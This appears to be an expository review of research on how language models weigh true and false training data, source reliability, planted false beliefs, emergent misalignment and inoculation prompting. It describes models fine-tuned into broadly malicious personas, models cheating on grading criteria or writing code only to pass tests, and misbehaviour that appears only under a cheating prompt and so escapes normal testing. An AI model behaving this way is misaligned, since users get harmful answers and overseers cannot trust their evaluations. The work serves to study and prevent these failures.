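Suppose 70% of the documents on some question give the right answer, 30% give the same wrong one, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. A model that gives the answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has the lowest possible log loss, 0.88 bits per answer. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 averages 2.00 bits. If the proportions were reversed, the best predictor would favor the wrong answer. Log loss measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, so the truth of a statement matters only if it helps the model predict the text.

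It can help when the context contains clues about the source. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated how much. In their artificial data, each sequence makes two statements, such as the capitals of two countries. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that uses the first statement to work out which kind of sequence it is reading saves

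H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second, if there are very many possible answers. The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

This rewards a model for distinguishing true text from false text, but not for preferring the truth. When 99% of the sequences were true, small transformers learned the facts within about 1,000 training batches. At that stage, they predicted the correct second answer even after a false first statement. Their activations did not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the models began to give the correct answer a lower probability in false sequences, which reduced their loss.

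Llama 3 8B, an open language model, has a similar tendency. It gave the correct ending of a sentence 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues then shifted the model's activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones, and the correct ending became more probable again. This is evidence that the model represents something close to truth and uses it, although in their artificial data "true" means only matching what usually appears in the training data.

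The saving depends on false statements occurring together. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence that false claims cluster, because the labels describe whether an event happened, and an accurate article can report that something did not happen.

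### The compression argument

Truth might still have an indirect advantage, because true answers to different questions usually follow from the same few rules. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. If every incorrect solution contains one of 12 possible errors, chosen at random, recording which error it contains takes log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits, or about 17,900 bits for the whole set. A single false rule, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c, might take 100 bits and needs to be stated only once. A two-part code therefore needs far more bits for scattered errors than for a consistent false system, which takes about as many bits as the true one.

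Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, started from this argument, which suggests that a trained model should give correct answers more probability than scattered errors, but no more than it gives answers that follow a consistent false rule.

The argument has a gap, though, because a short hypothesis can describe the data: half the solutions are correct, and the rest contain one of 12 errors. This hypothesis gives the correct solution a probability of exactly one half, and raising that to 0.59 would add 0.024 bits to the average loss per solution. The extra bits needed to record errors therefore wouldn't lead even an ideal compressor to favor the truth. Any preference for it must come from the ways a real network falls short of the ideal.

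### Correct and incorrect solutions side by side

Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In the random condition, the incorrect solution contained an arbitrary mistake, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, the incorrect solutions to all problems of the same type used the same false rule.

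The usual test of a model's preference compares the probabilities of the correct answer and one incorrect answer, which is misleading when several errors are possible. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of N errors 0.5/N. With 12 errors, each gets about 0.042, so the correct answer is more probable in every comparison. Yet the model has no preference for it, since half its probability is on errors. Increasing the number of possible errors therefore raises the pairwise score without changing the correct answer's probability.

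Krestnikov instead listed every incorrect solution that the error generator could produce for a problem, and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that matches frequencies has a share of exactly 50%, whether it has memorized the one error it saw or spreads its probability over all the possible ones. These are the average results for four training runs at each size:

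| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | Coherent rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 9 points above its 50% baseline, while pairwise accuracy showed an advantage of 37 points. At the smaller sizes, pairwise accuracy indicated a strong preference for correct solutions, but the share showed no preference.

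The smallest models may have low shares because they hadn't learned to do the problems, rather than because they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems without any errors, the largest gave the correct answer 99.7% of the probability, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%, and the rest went to errors that had never appeared in training. In another version of the experiment, where each problem appeared with a correct or an incorrect solution but not both, the share was 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million.

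The coherent rule had only one false answer per problem, so the number of possible errors can't explain that result. The shares for this rule were slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Larger models were no less susceptible to the false rule than smaller ones.

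Models can also favor a consistent false rule when it is more common in the training data than the correct one. The smallest models favored the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has a single false answer. It is also fair for Wikipedia paragraphs in which a fixed scheme replaced names throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan". In that test, models favored the original version of new paragraphs in only 45.9 to 48.7% of comparisons.

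Scattered errors received less weight than their frequency in the training data would predict. In a run with four different random errors for every correct solution, matching frequencies would have given the correct solution a 20% share. At 86 million parameters, its share was 36.1%.

Scattered errors also do less harm than a coherent false rule when a model outputs its most probable answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and 12 errors divide the other 0.6 equally, each error has only 0.05, so the model answers correctly. If a false rule put the whole 0.6 on one wrong answer, the model would give that answer instead. In Krestnikov's tests, the largest models solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the coherent rule. Part of this gap could exist even if both kinds of training gave the correct answers the same probability.

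### Two tests of compression that failed

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper presented two further experiments as evidence that compression causes the preference. The current version withdraws that interpretation of both.

In one experiment, the errors came from several compact false rules, one chosen at random for each problem. Recording the choice takes extra bits, so under the compression argument, adding rules should help the correct answers. For models with 3.5 million parameters, pairwise accuracy rose from 47.0% with one rule to 79.1% with two and 90.1% with ten. But the correct answer's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The additional rules spread the probability on false answers across more of them without moving any of it to the correct one.

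The other experiment used a single false rule and made it longer. The rule multiplied two numbers correctly, then added an offset from a stored table, with one of the numbers determining which entry to use. A table with more entries takes more bits to describe, so the share should have risen with the length of the table. At 86 million parameters, the results were:

| Entries in the table | Correct answer against the one false answer in the data | Correct answer against all possible false answers |
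|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

Counting all the offsets removes the trend in the middle column that seems to confirm the prediction. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over the possible offsets, which leaves less for the one the rule produces.

The table with one entry is an exception to the finding that models don't filter coherent rules. It adds the same offset every time, so it is a consistent false rule with one false answer per problem, and its solutions are as long as the correct ones. The correct answer still had a share above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest models to 55.6% in the largest. The extra step this rule adds to the true rule probably doesn't explain the result, because longer tables should then have helped the correct answer further. Krestnikov notes that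 the rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but has no tested explanation.

### False answers that a model can predict

A further experiment varied how easily a model could predict which false answer would appear. It used larger transformers, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems that were not in the training data. Krestnikov compared the correct answer with the same set of about 17 or 18 false answers per problem in each of the conditions below, which differed only in how the training data picked one of them. These are the shares for models with 474 million parameters:

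| What determines the false answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem, by a rule the model never learned | 54.8% |
| The sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| The sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |

The correct answer's share fell from 5 points above the baseline to 7 points below it when a single visible digit determined the error. The gap between random errors and errors determined by one digit was about as large in the biggest models. In a separate condition with one coherent rule, the share was again close to 50% at every model size.

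A share of 43.4% isn't clear evidence of a preference for falsehood. The correct answer was more probable than the false answer that the digit selected, with 65.1% of the probability shared between those two. The share fell below 50% because the model also gave probability to other false answers, so it may have been less sure of the correct answer. The two training sets also contained different problems, and the model may have learned the correct method better from one than from the other.

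Another reason for caution about predictability as the explanation is that the variety of errors also differed between conditions. When three digits determined the error, the correct answer had 91.6% of the combined probability of the correct answer and the selected false one. A model that spread its false probability evenly over the ten answers available to that rule would give 10/11, or 90.9%, so the model had apparently not learned the rule. Its share was still 6 points lower than in the chance condition, where the errors came from the full set of 17 or 18. About half of the swing from 54.9 to 43.4% may therefore come from the variety of errors in the training data rather than their predictability.

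The evidence supports only the broadest prediction of the compression argument. Sufficiently large models give correct answers somewhat more probability than scattered errors, but in most of the conditions tested they don't favor correct answers over a consistent false system. The finer prediction, that a false system loses more probability the longer its description is, failed both times Krestnikov tested it with the share. The models tested are far smaller than commercial ones, and nearly all the evidence comes from one family of mathematical problems. A developer who relies on training to filter out errors would have little protection against false claims that agree with one another.

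### Learning from reliable and unreliable sources

Krestnikov's correct and incorrect solutions carried no sign of their source. Real documents often contain such signs, and a model could use them to adjust how much it learns from each document. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this with two artificial sources in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

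One experiment used facts about 4,000 famous people, with their names replaced by random strings. The training data contained questions about these aliases, such as what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". Separate documents defined the aliases, for instance by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.

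The experiment had two stages:

1. The experimenters trained Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the questions and definitions together.
2. They trained it further on definitions of new aliases, again with one tag or the other but with no questions. All the new definitions were correct.

They then asked the model about the new aliases. Across 20 runs, it answered slightly but consistently better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Its training loss was practically the same on both kinds of definition, so it had learned to predict both equally well, but the tag affected how far it used a definition to answer questions in other contexts. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this. The model must have acquired the tendency in the first stage, which is why the researchers call it implicit meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

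The difference grew as the tags became more reliable in the first stage, and it disappeared when they carried no information. When 95% of the definitions matched their tag, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the wrong definitions. The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

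The model resembles a Bayesian who has learned that one source is usually right. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result this way, treating the source's reliability as a hypothesis that the model infers from its training data. But some of the evidence doesn't fit. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen before. A learner that relied on the good source should do best on that source. They also couldn't read from the model's activations, in the standard set-up, which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers.

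They suggest a simpler mechanism. A training step on a definition changes the parameters in a direction that may or may not also improve the answers to related questions. After the first stage, the directions for definitions and questions were more alike for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one, even for aliases the model had not yet seen. A step on a definition with the reliable tag therefore helped more with the questions. Larger batches weakened the effect, as expected if the randomness of SGD encouraged this alignment. However, they also made the model worse at everything, so the cause remains uncertain.

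Labels that identify a document's source also make ordinary pretraining more efficient. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models given detailed information about each document's source and quality needed 60 billion tokens to match models trained normally on 100 billion. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that web addresses helped just as much when they were replaced with meaningless codes. The benefit must therefore come from indicating which documents share an address, rather than from a respected name. One proposed explanation is that models learn to give useful sources more weight, but neither study tests whether they learn to discount inaccurate ones.

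Names that suggest authority seem to matter little. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Whether the documents named famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none made no clear difference to how often the model's answers agreed with the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect of the training somewhat. The contrast with the tag experiment makes sense, because a tag that is always right is a much stronger signal than the mention of a university.

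The claim's plausibility before training did matter. Across 24 false claims, the probability the original model gave the false version explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of how well training had instilled it. Claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible ones needed more. One would expect this if a prior and accumulating evidence together determined the outcome. But the documents were variations on a single invented story, and a careful Bayesian wouldn't count each one as new evidence.

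Repetition has a similar effect when the conflicting documents are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models and found that they favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim reversed this preference.

### Training on text marked as false

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found that clear warnings that a training document was false did almost nothing to stop a model from adopting its claims, though they would stop a careful reader. The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. One set of about 10,000 documents described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Other sets described a dentist, 24 novelists and 50 other subjects, all invented. In one condition, strongly worded passages before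 and after each document stated that its contents were untrue.

The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the claims as false. The last column is for a remedy that Penman developed, which used the documents without warnings:

| Subject | No warnings | Warnings | Penman's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| Dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| Novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
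| Other subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The model can understand this kind of warning, since it works when the model reads it in the prompt. Penman suggests that the warning may have little influence in training because it makes up so few of the tokens. Another possible reason is that log loss rewards the model for predicting the document, which makes the same false statements whether or not a warning precedes it. The model could learn either that Sheeran won or that texts with such warnings say he won, and both predict the training documents equally well. When the false statements are about an invented dentist, no other text contradicts them.

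Labels should have more influence when they help to predict the text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training on nearly 500,000 documents covering 1,025 facts, each document preceded by a tag stating a fact that the document takes for granted. The model isn't trained to predict the tag, but reading it makes the document easier to predict. When the tag stated a false fact, training at three different learning rates led to the same level of belief within 64 steps. Such training rewards a general rule that whatever the tag states holds in the text that follows. A warning that a document is false helps much less to predict the document's next word.

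Penman's remedy, called Goggles, changes the training steps instead of the text. First, a prompt tells a copy of the model that the documents are fictional, and the copy answers questions about them. A small network then learns to alter each training step so that a model trained on the documents without that prompt will give similar answers. Once trained, this network also works on documents it has never seen. A simpler remedy trains the model on the prompted copy's answers. It worked at least as well in the dentist example, where every answer treated the claims as false, but it needs new questions and answers for each subject.

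In another version of Goggles, the prompt attributed the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The trained model then treated the claims as false in 90 to 99% of its answers, and it often named this supposed source when asked whether the claims were real. A model's parameters can therefore store a claim together with its origin, even though ordinary training on the warnings did not produce this result. Penman tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, and trained small add-on matrices instead of all its parameters.

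Most of these studies measure what a model has learned by asking it about the claim, which can exaggerate how much weight the model gives the claim in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu (*Misinformation Without Triggers*, 2026) trained eight models on unlabeled false documents. Asked directly, the models chose the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time. In a game whose choices depended on the same facts, their rate of false choices was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than that of models trained on matching true documents. Slocum and colleagues found much wider effects, including in code and rough numerical estimates. The variety of their documents may be part of the reason. When they used the same number of documents but made them less varied, the model answered direct questions about as before but applied the false claim less often in other tasks.

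## When several hypotheses fit the training data equally well

Penman's documents about Ed Sheeran, which carry warnings, fit two hypotheses equally well: that Sheeran won the race, and that texts with such warnings say he did. The likelihood ratio in the odds formula is then 1, so the prior odds don't change, however many examples there are.

A few examples that distinguish the hypotheses can break the tie. Suppose the prior favors one hypothesis by 4 to 1, or 2 bits, and one example in 10,000 provides 1 bit of evidence for the other. The odds would be even after about 20,000 examples, or after two if someone knew which examples to select.

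Experiments are needed to tell whether more data of the same kind makes a difference to a neural network. Networks rarely fit their data perfectly, so small differences in loss can add up over many examples. Longer training can also change a network even when the examples contain no new evidence.

### Ambiguous data and separating tests

Researchers usually train a network on ambiguous data, then test it on inputs where the hypotheses disagree, as Chan and colleagues did with their two-feature items. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a version with English questions. To turn "The bird that can sing is happy" into a question, a speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front: "Is the bird that can sing happy?" A cruder rule, based on word order, moves the first auxiliary verb, which works for simple sentences but here gives "Can the bird that sing is happy?"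 The training data fit both rules. On the test sentences, the grammatical rule scores 100% and the word-order rule scores 0%.

Most networks trained from different random starting points scored close to either 0% or 100%, so these runs had each settled on a single rule instead of averaging the two. An average over runs would have hidden this split. The mix of training sentences and the size of the network affected how many runs learned each rule. With one mix, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, while three-layer networks clustered around 70%.

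In a pretrained language model, the preference between tied hypotheses can come from what the model already represents. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports experiments that replaced the answers to a factual question with arbitrary animals. For example, if the question is which continent a city is in, every European city might get "crab". The model learned the animals for some of the cities without being told the rule. A memorized list and the rule "European cities get crab" fit that training data equally well, but only the rule gives the right animal for a new European city.

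Across 70 such relations, the models generalized best when a linear readout could already recover the original answer from their activations. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each of 11 models, and it persisted after controls for how accurately the model recalled the original facts and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text. A model can thus recall a fact accurately and still fail to learn a new rule based on it.

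### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in 20% of samples for eight selected questions and 6% for a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

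In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended this to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

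Bad car advice fits at least two hypotheses about the speaker. Suppose that, before fine-tuning on such advice, a model gives a weight of 1 in 1,000 to a speaker who gives bad advice about everything, and 1 in 100,000 to one who gives bad advice only about cars. If both are equally likely to produce the training answers, fine-tuning leaves the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of the general hypothesis. Examples from other subjects would change these odds. If the general bad adviser answers health questions correctly only 10% of the time and the narrow one always does, each correct health answer in the data favors the narrow hypothesis by a factor of 10 (3.3 bits), so two of them make the odds even.

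Wang and colleagues' attempts to repair a misaligned model fit this account. They trained the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code on correct health advice, and after 35 steps only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. Training on secure code instead reduced misalignment at least as much, and left the model less likely to write insecure code than training on health advice did. The health advice had apparently removed the general bad behavior but left more of the narrow habit, as we would expect under the hypothesis of a speaker who is bad only at code.

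The researchers also looked for the general hypothesis inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to get 2.1 million candidates. They ranked these features by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning, then added or subtracted the top ones to see whether behavior changed. The most effective feature is active in pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their bad behavior. Several other features concerned sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

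Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches a model many personas. Strengthening a bad one reduces the loss by making the narrow training answers more probable, but it also affects answers on every other subject. The persona selection model, a framework that *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarizes, similarly treats fine-tuning data as evidence about the assistant's character. It does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether a persona can explain all of the model's behavior.

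### Inference or a by-product of training?

Other explanations point to how training works. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. These measures describe the network's parameters, so the prior preference for the general solution would come at least partly from how the network implements each solution. Zhang and colleagues tested whether varying the learning-rate schedule could avoid this preference when training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their comparisons, models that fitted the narrow data more closely were also more broadly misaligned.

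Results from one of their datasets are hard to explain by personas alone. They took chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, even though nobody would infer a malicious author from them. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also overwrite earlier safety training, so some of the bad behavior may be a return to how the models behaved before that training.

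*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning erodes a model's ability to tell personas apart. When the fine-tuned models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers varied more when the same question was repeated. It is not obvious why confidently switching to one bad persona would make a model less consistent at playing others.

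Timing is another difficulty for the simplest Bayesian account, in which the odds between two hypotheses stay fixed during training if both give the same probability to all the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, and that stopping early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. It found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, although other studies have found it in much smaller ones. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when different judges score the same outputs.

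Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to separate the two kinds of explanation. On the inference account, the model treats bad data as evidence about the author and revises an estimate of the author that it uses everywhere. On the accumulation account, training makes whatever changes reduce the loss, and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated answers. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model's activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. To isolate the speaker from the content, Nadaf gave the model identical responses attributed to each speaker.

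Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So the structure existed before fine-tuning and could cause the broad behavior. But removing the directions also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the training data taught. The removal might have left the model unable to represent any bad adviser, including one who is bad on a single subject, so it doesn't show why the model learns the general version rather than the narrow one.

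The inference account also predicts that bad advice on four subjects should favor the general hypothesis more than the same amount on one, because a speaker who is bad at only one subject no longer fits the data. When Nadaf spread the same amount of bad data over four subjects, 26.9% of answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one subject, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of prewritten misaligned answers, showed a reliable but small effect. The security-course contrast was also weak in this model. The first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones more than the same code with an educational framing did, but after 375 steps, models trained on the educational versions gave at least as many misaligned answers.

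### Old bird names and the value of contrast

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the model began to answer other questions as if it lived in the 19th century. They call this weird generalization. The training data fit a 19th-century speaker and an assistant that prefers old bird names equally well, but pretraining text presumably contains far more examples of 19th-century speakers.

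In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) most directly tested whether more ambiguous data helps. They used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs don't visibly contain it. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained the original model on these lists, which contained no German, and asked it ordinary questions with and without the name Michael.

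In this training data, the name and the number task always occur together, so either could account for whatever trace of German the lists contain. Ordinary questions include the name but not the task, which separates the two hypotheses. As contrast, Clarke and colleagues added lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction:

| Training data | German answers to questions naming Michael |
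|---|---|
| 5,000 lists for Michael | 0% |
| The same lists, with as many training steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 lists for Michael | at most 4.0% |
| 5,000 lists for Michael and 100,000 for other users | 72.0% |

The added lists contain no German. They help because they rule out the hypothesis that the number task is responsible for the German answers, which leaves the name as the explanation. Questions that named someone else got no German answers.

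Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with ridge regression, whose penalty on large coefficients acts as a prior. The task is a much more prominent feature than a name, so a small coefficient on it can explain the data, and the penalty favors that explanation. With n_p examples for Michael and n_c contrasting ones, the fraction of the trait that carries over to ordinary questions is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

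where a and c measure how strongly the penalty resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name, and q is the similarity of the contrasting examples to the others, from 0 to 1. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 examples for Michael give L = 0.03, and 100,000 still give 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched contrasting examples to the original 5,000 raises it to 0.76.

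In training examples about birds, Clarke and colleagues put "Michael" before requests answered with old bird names, and other personal names before requests answered with current bird names. With 600 old-name examples alone, at most 10% of the answers to prompts with "Michael" sounded like they were from the 19th century. With 20,000 contrasting examples, the figure was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma 3 4B, though the model that judged the answers was lenient. General instruction data had no such effect, because it doesn't separate the name from the bird task.

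A small image classifier behaved similarly, so the effect is not specific to language models. The experimenters put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The trained classifier labeled only 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that share rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labeled images of the other digits reduced it to 6.2%.

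Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 lists without any contrast. This is the one clear exception to the rule that more data of the same kind doesn't help, and the regression model can't explain it. The optimizer also mattered. When the experimenters trained Gemma with plain SGD instead of a method that adapts the step size for each parameter, it never learned the German response. A theory based only on the data and a fixed prior over functions would not explain either result.

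Reading the training data may not reveal what a model will learn, because the data don't contain the model's prior. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. Machine learning researchers read examples from 64 datasets and correctly identified a behavior the dataset would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86%. The search favored datasets with hidden effects, so the effects of typical training data may be easier to predict.

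### Explaining the data away in the prompt

If a model adopts an unwanted hypothesis because it explains the training data, a developer can supply another explanation. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added request, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals.

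Suppose the original model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.001. Each Spanish answer then favors the hypothesis "this assistant always speaks Spanish" over the model's existing behavior by almost 10 bits. If the prompt asks for Spanish and the model already complies 95% of the time, the same answer provides only 0.07 bits. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the part that the prompt explains as

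A(x, y) = log P₀(y | x, with the request) − log P₀(y | x, without it)

where P₀ is the original model, x the user's message and y the training answer. In the example, A is 9.9 bits, which leaves almost nothing for training to explain by changing the model.

Tan and colleagues explain the mechanism in terms of optimization, saying that the request makes the behavior less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change globally. This is compatible with the Bayesian description, since log loss measures surprise and training responds to it.

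The method also works against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated it for three datasets, one containing only unusual opinions about art and music. The models still learned the narrow behavior. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them failed. The security-course framing may have worked in the original experiments for the same reason.

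Tan and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They taught a model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Using the prompt "You are Bob" during this training prevented the model from learning Spanish as a general habit about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. A prompt can therefore work through an association the model has only just learned, though not reliably.

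If inoculation works by explaining the data, prompts that produce more of the unwanted behavior in the original model should work better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on several tasks in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. The correlation between how much of the behavior a prompt produced and how well it worked was 0.90 for a task with a shortcut, in which restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings. It was 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 both for agreeing with users' wrong answers and for code written only to pass a known test.

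The probability that the original model gives to the behavior evidently explains only part of how well a prompt works as an inoculation. One prompt that contained an example of cheating code was among the best inoculations, even though it did not make the original model cheat more often. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" also worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

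Inoculation also leaves the model able to produce the unwanted behavior. The training data support the hypothesis "misbehave when asked to", and contrasting examples strengthen that support. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that cheated on a task's grading criteria, with a prompt that asked the model to care only about passing. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt stayed at 4.5%, so a developer who tested the model only under normal conditions would have missed the increase. The 6.7% and 15.7% figures are each run's highest rates under the cheating prompt, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

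Developers can also benefit from contrast. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that leaving the request out of a small set of clean examples that demonstrate the desired behavior reduced leakage of the unwanted behavior and helped preserve desired traits.

### The world or the process that recorded it

In the fine-tuning experiments, asking the right question can separate the hypotheses. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses hypotheses that are harder to separate, starting from a thought experiment by Christiano and others. In it, a predictor is trained on camera footage of a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the footage looks the same as if nothing had happened, so an accurate predictor of footage would predict a diamond on the screen in both cases.

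Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor has to model both the world and the camera that records it, since almost anything in the world might affect the recording. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which people write about events, websites publish the text, and developers collect, filter and tokenize it for training. If a prompt says that a diamond is in a vault, the model has evidence only that this text was observed, which doesn't establish that the diamond is there.

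When several hypotheses fit the training data equally well, it is unclear exactly what the model has learned to predict. For example, "what a camera in this position would normally show" and "whatever signal arrives from this camera" assign the same probabilities to footage from a camera that nobody has interfered with. Their predictions differ once somebody covers the lens or replaces the signal. Footage of known tampering could therefore separate the two hypotheses, whereas more footage from normal days can't.

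Questions about the future raise a similar problem. A model asked for a research article from 2050 might predict what researchers will have written by then, or what a present-day page claiming to be from 2050 would contain. The training data include genuine text only from before a certain date, which counts heavily against hypotheses under which later text would probably have appeared too. If each document had a 1% chance of coming from after that date under some hypothesis, finding none among 10,000 documents would be 145 bits of evidence against that hypothesis. But a hypothesis in which newer text is collected later fits the existing data as well as one with a permanent cutoff.

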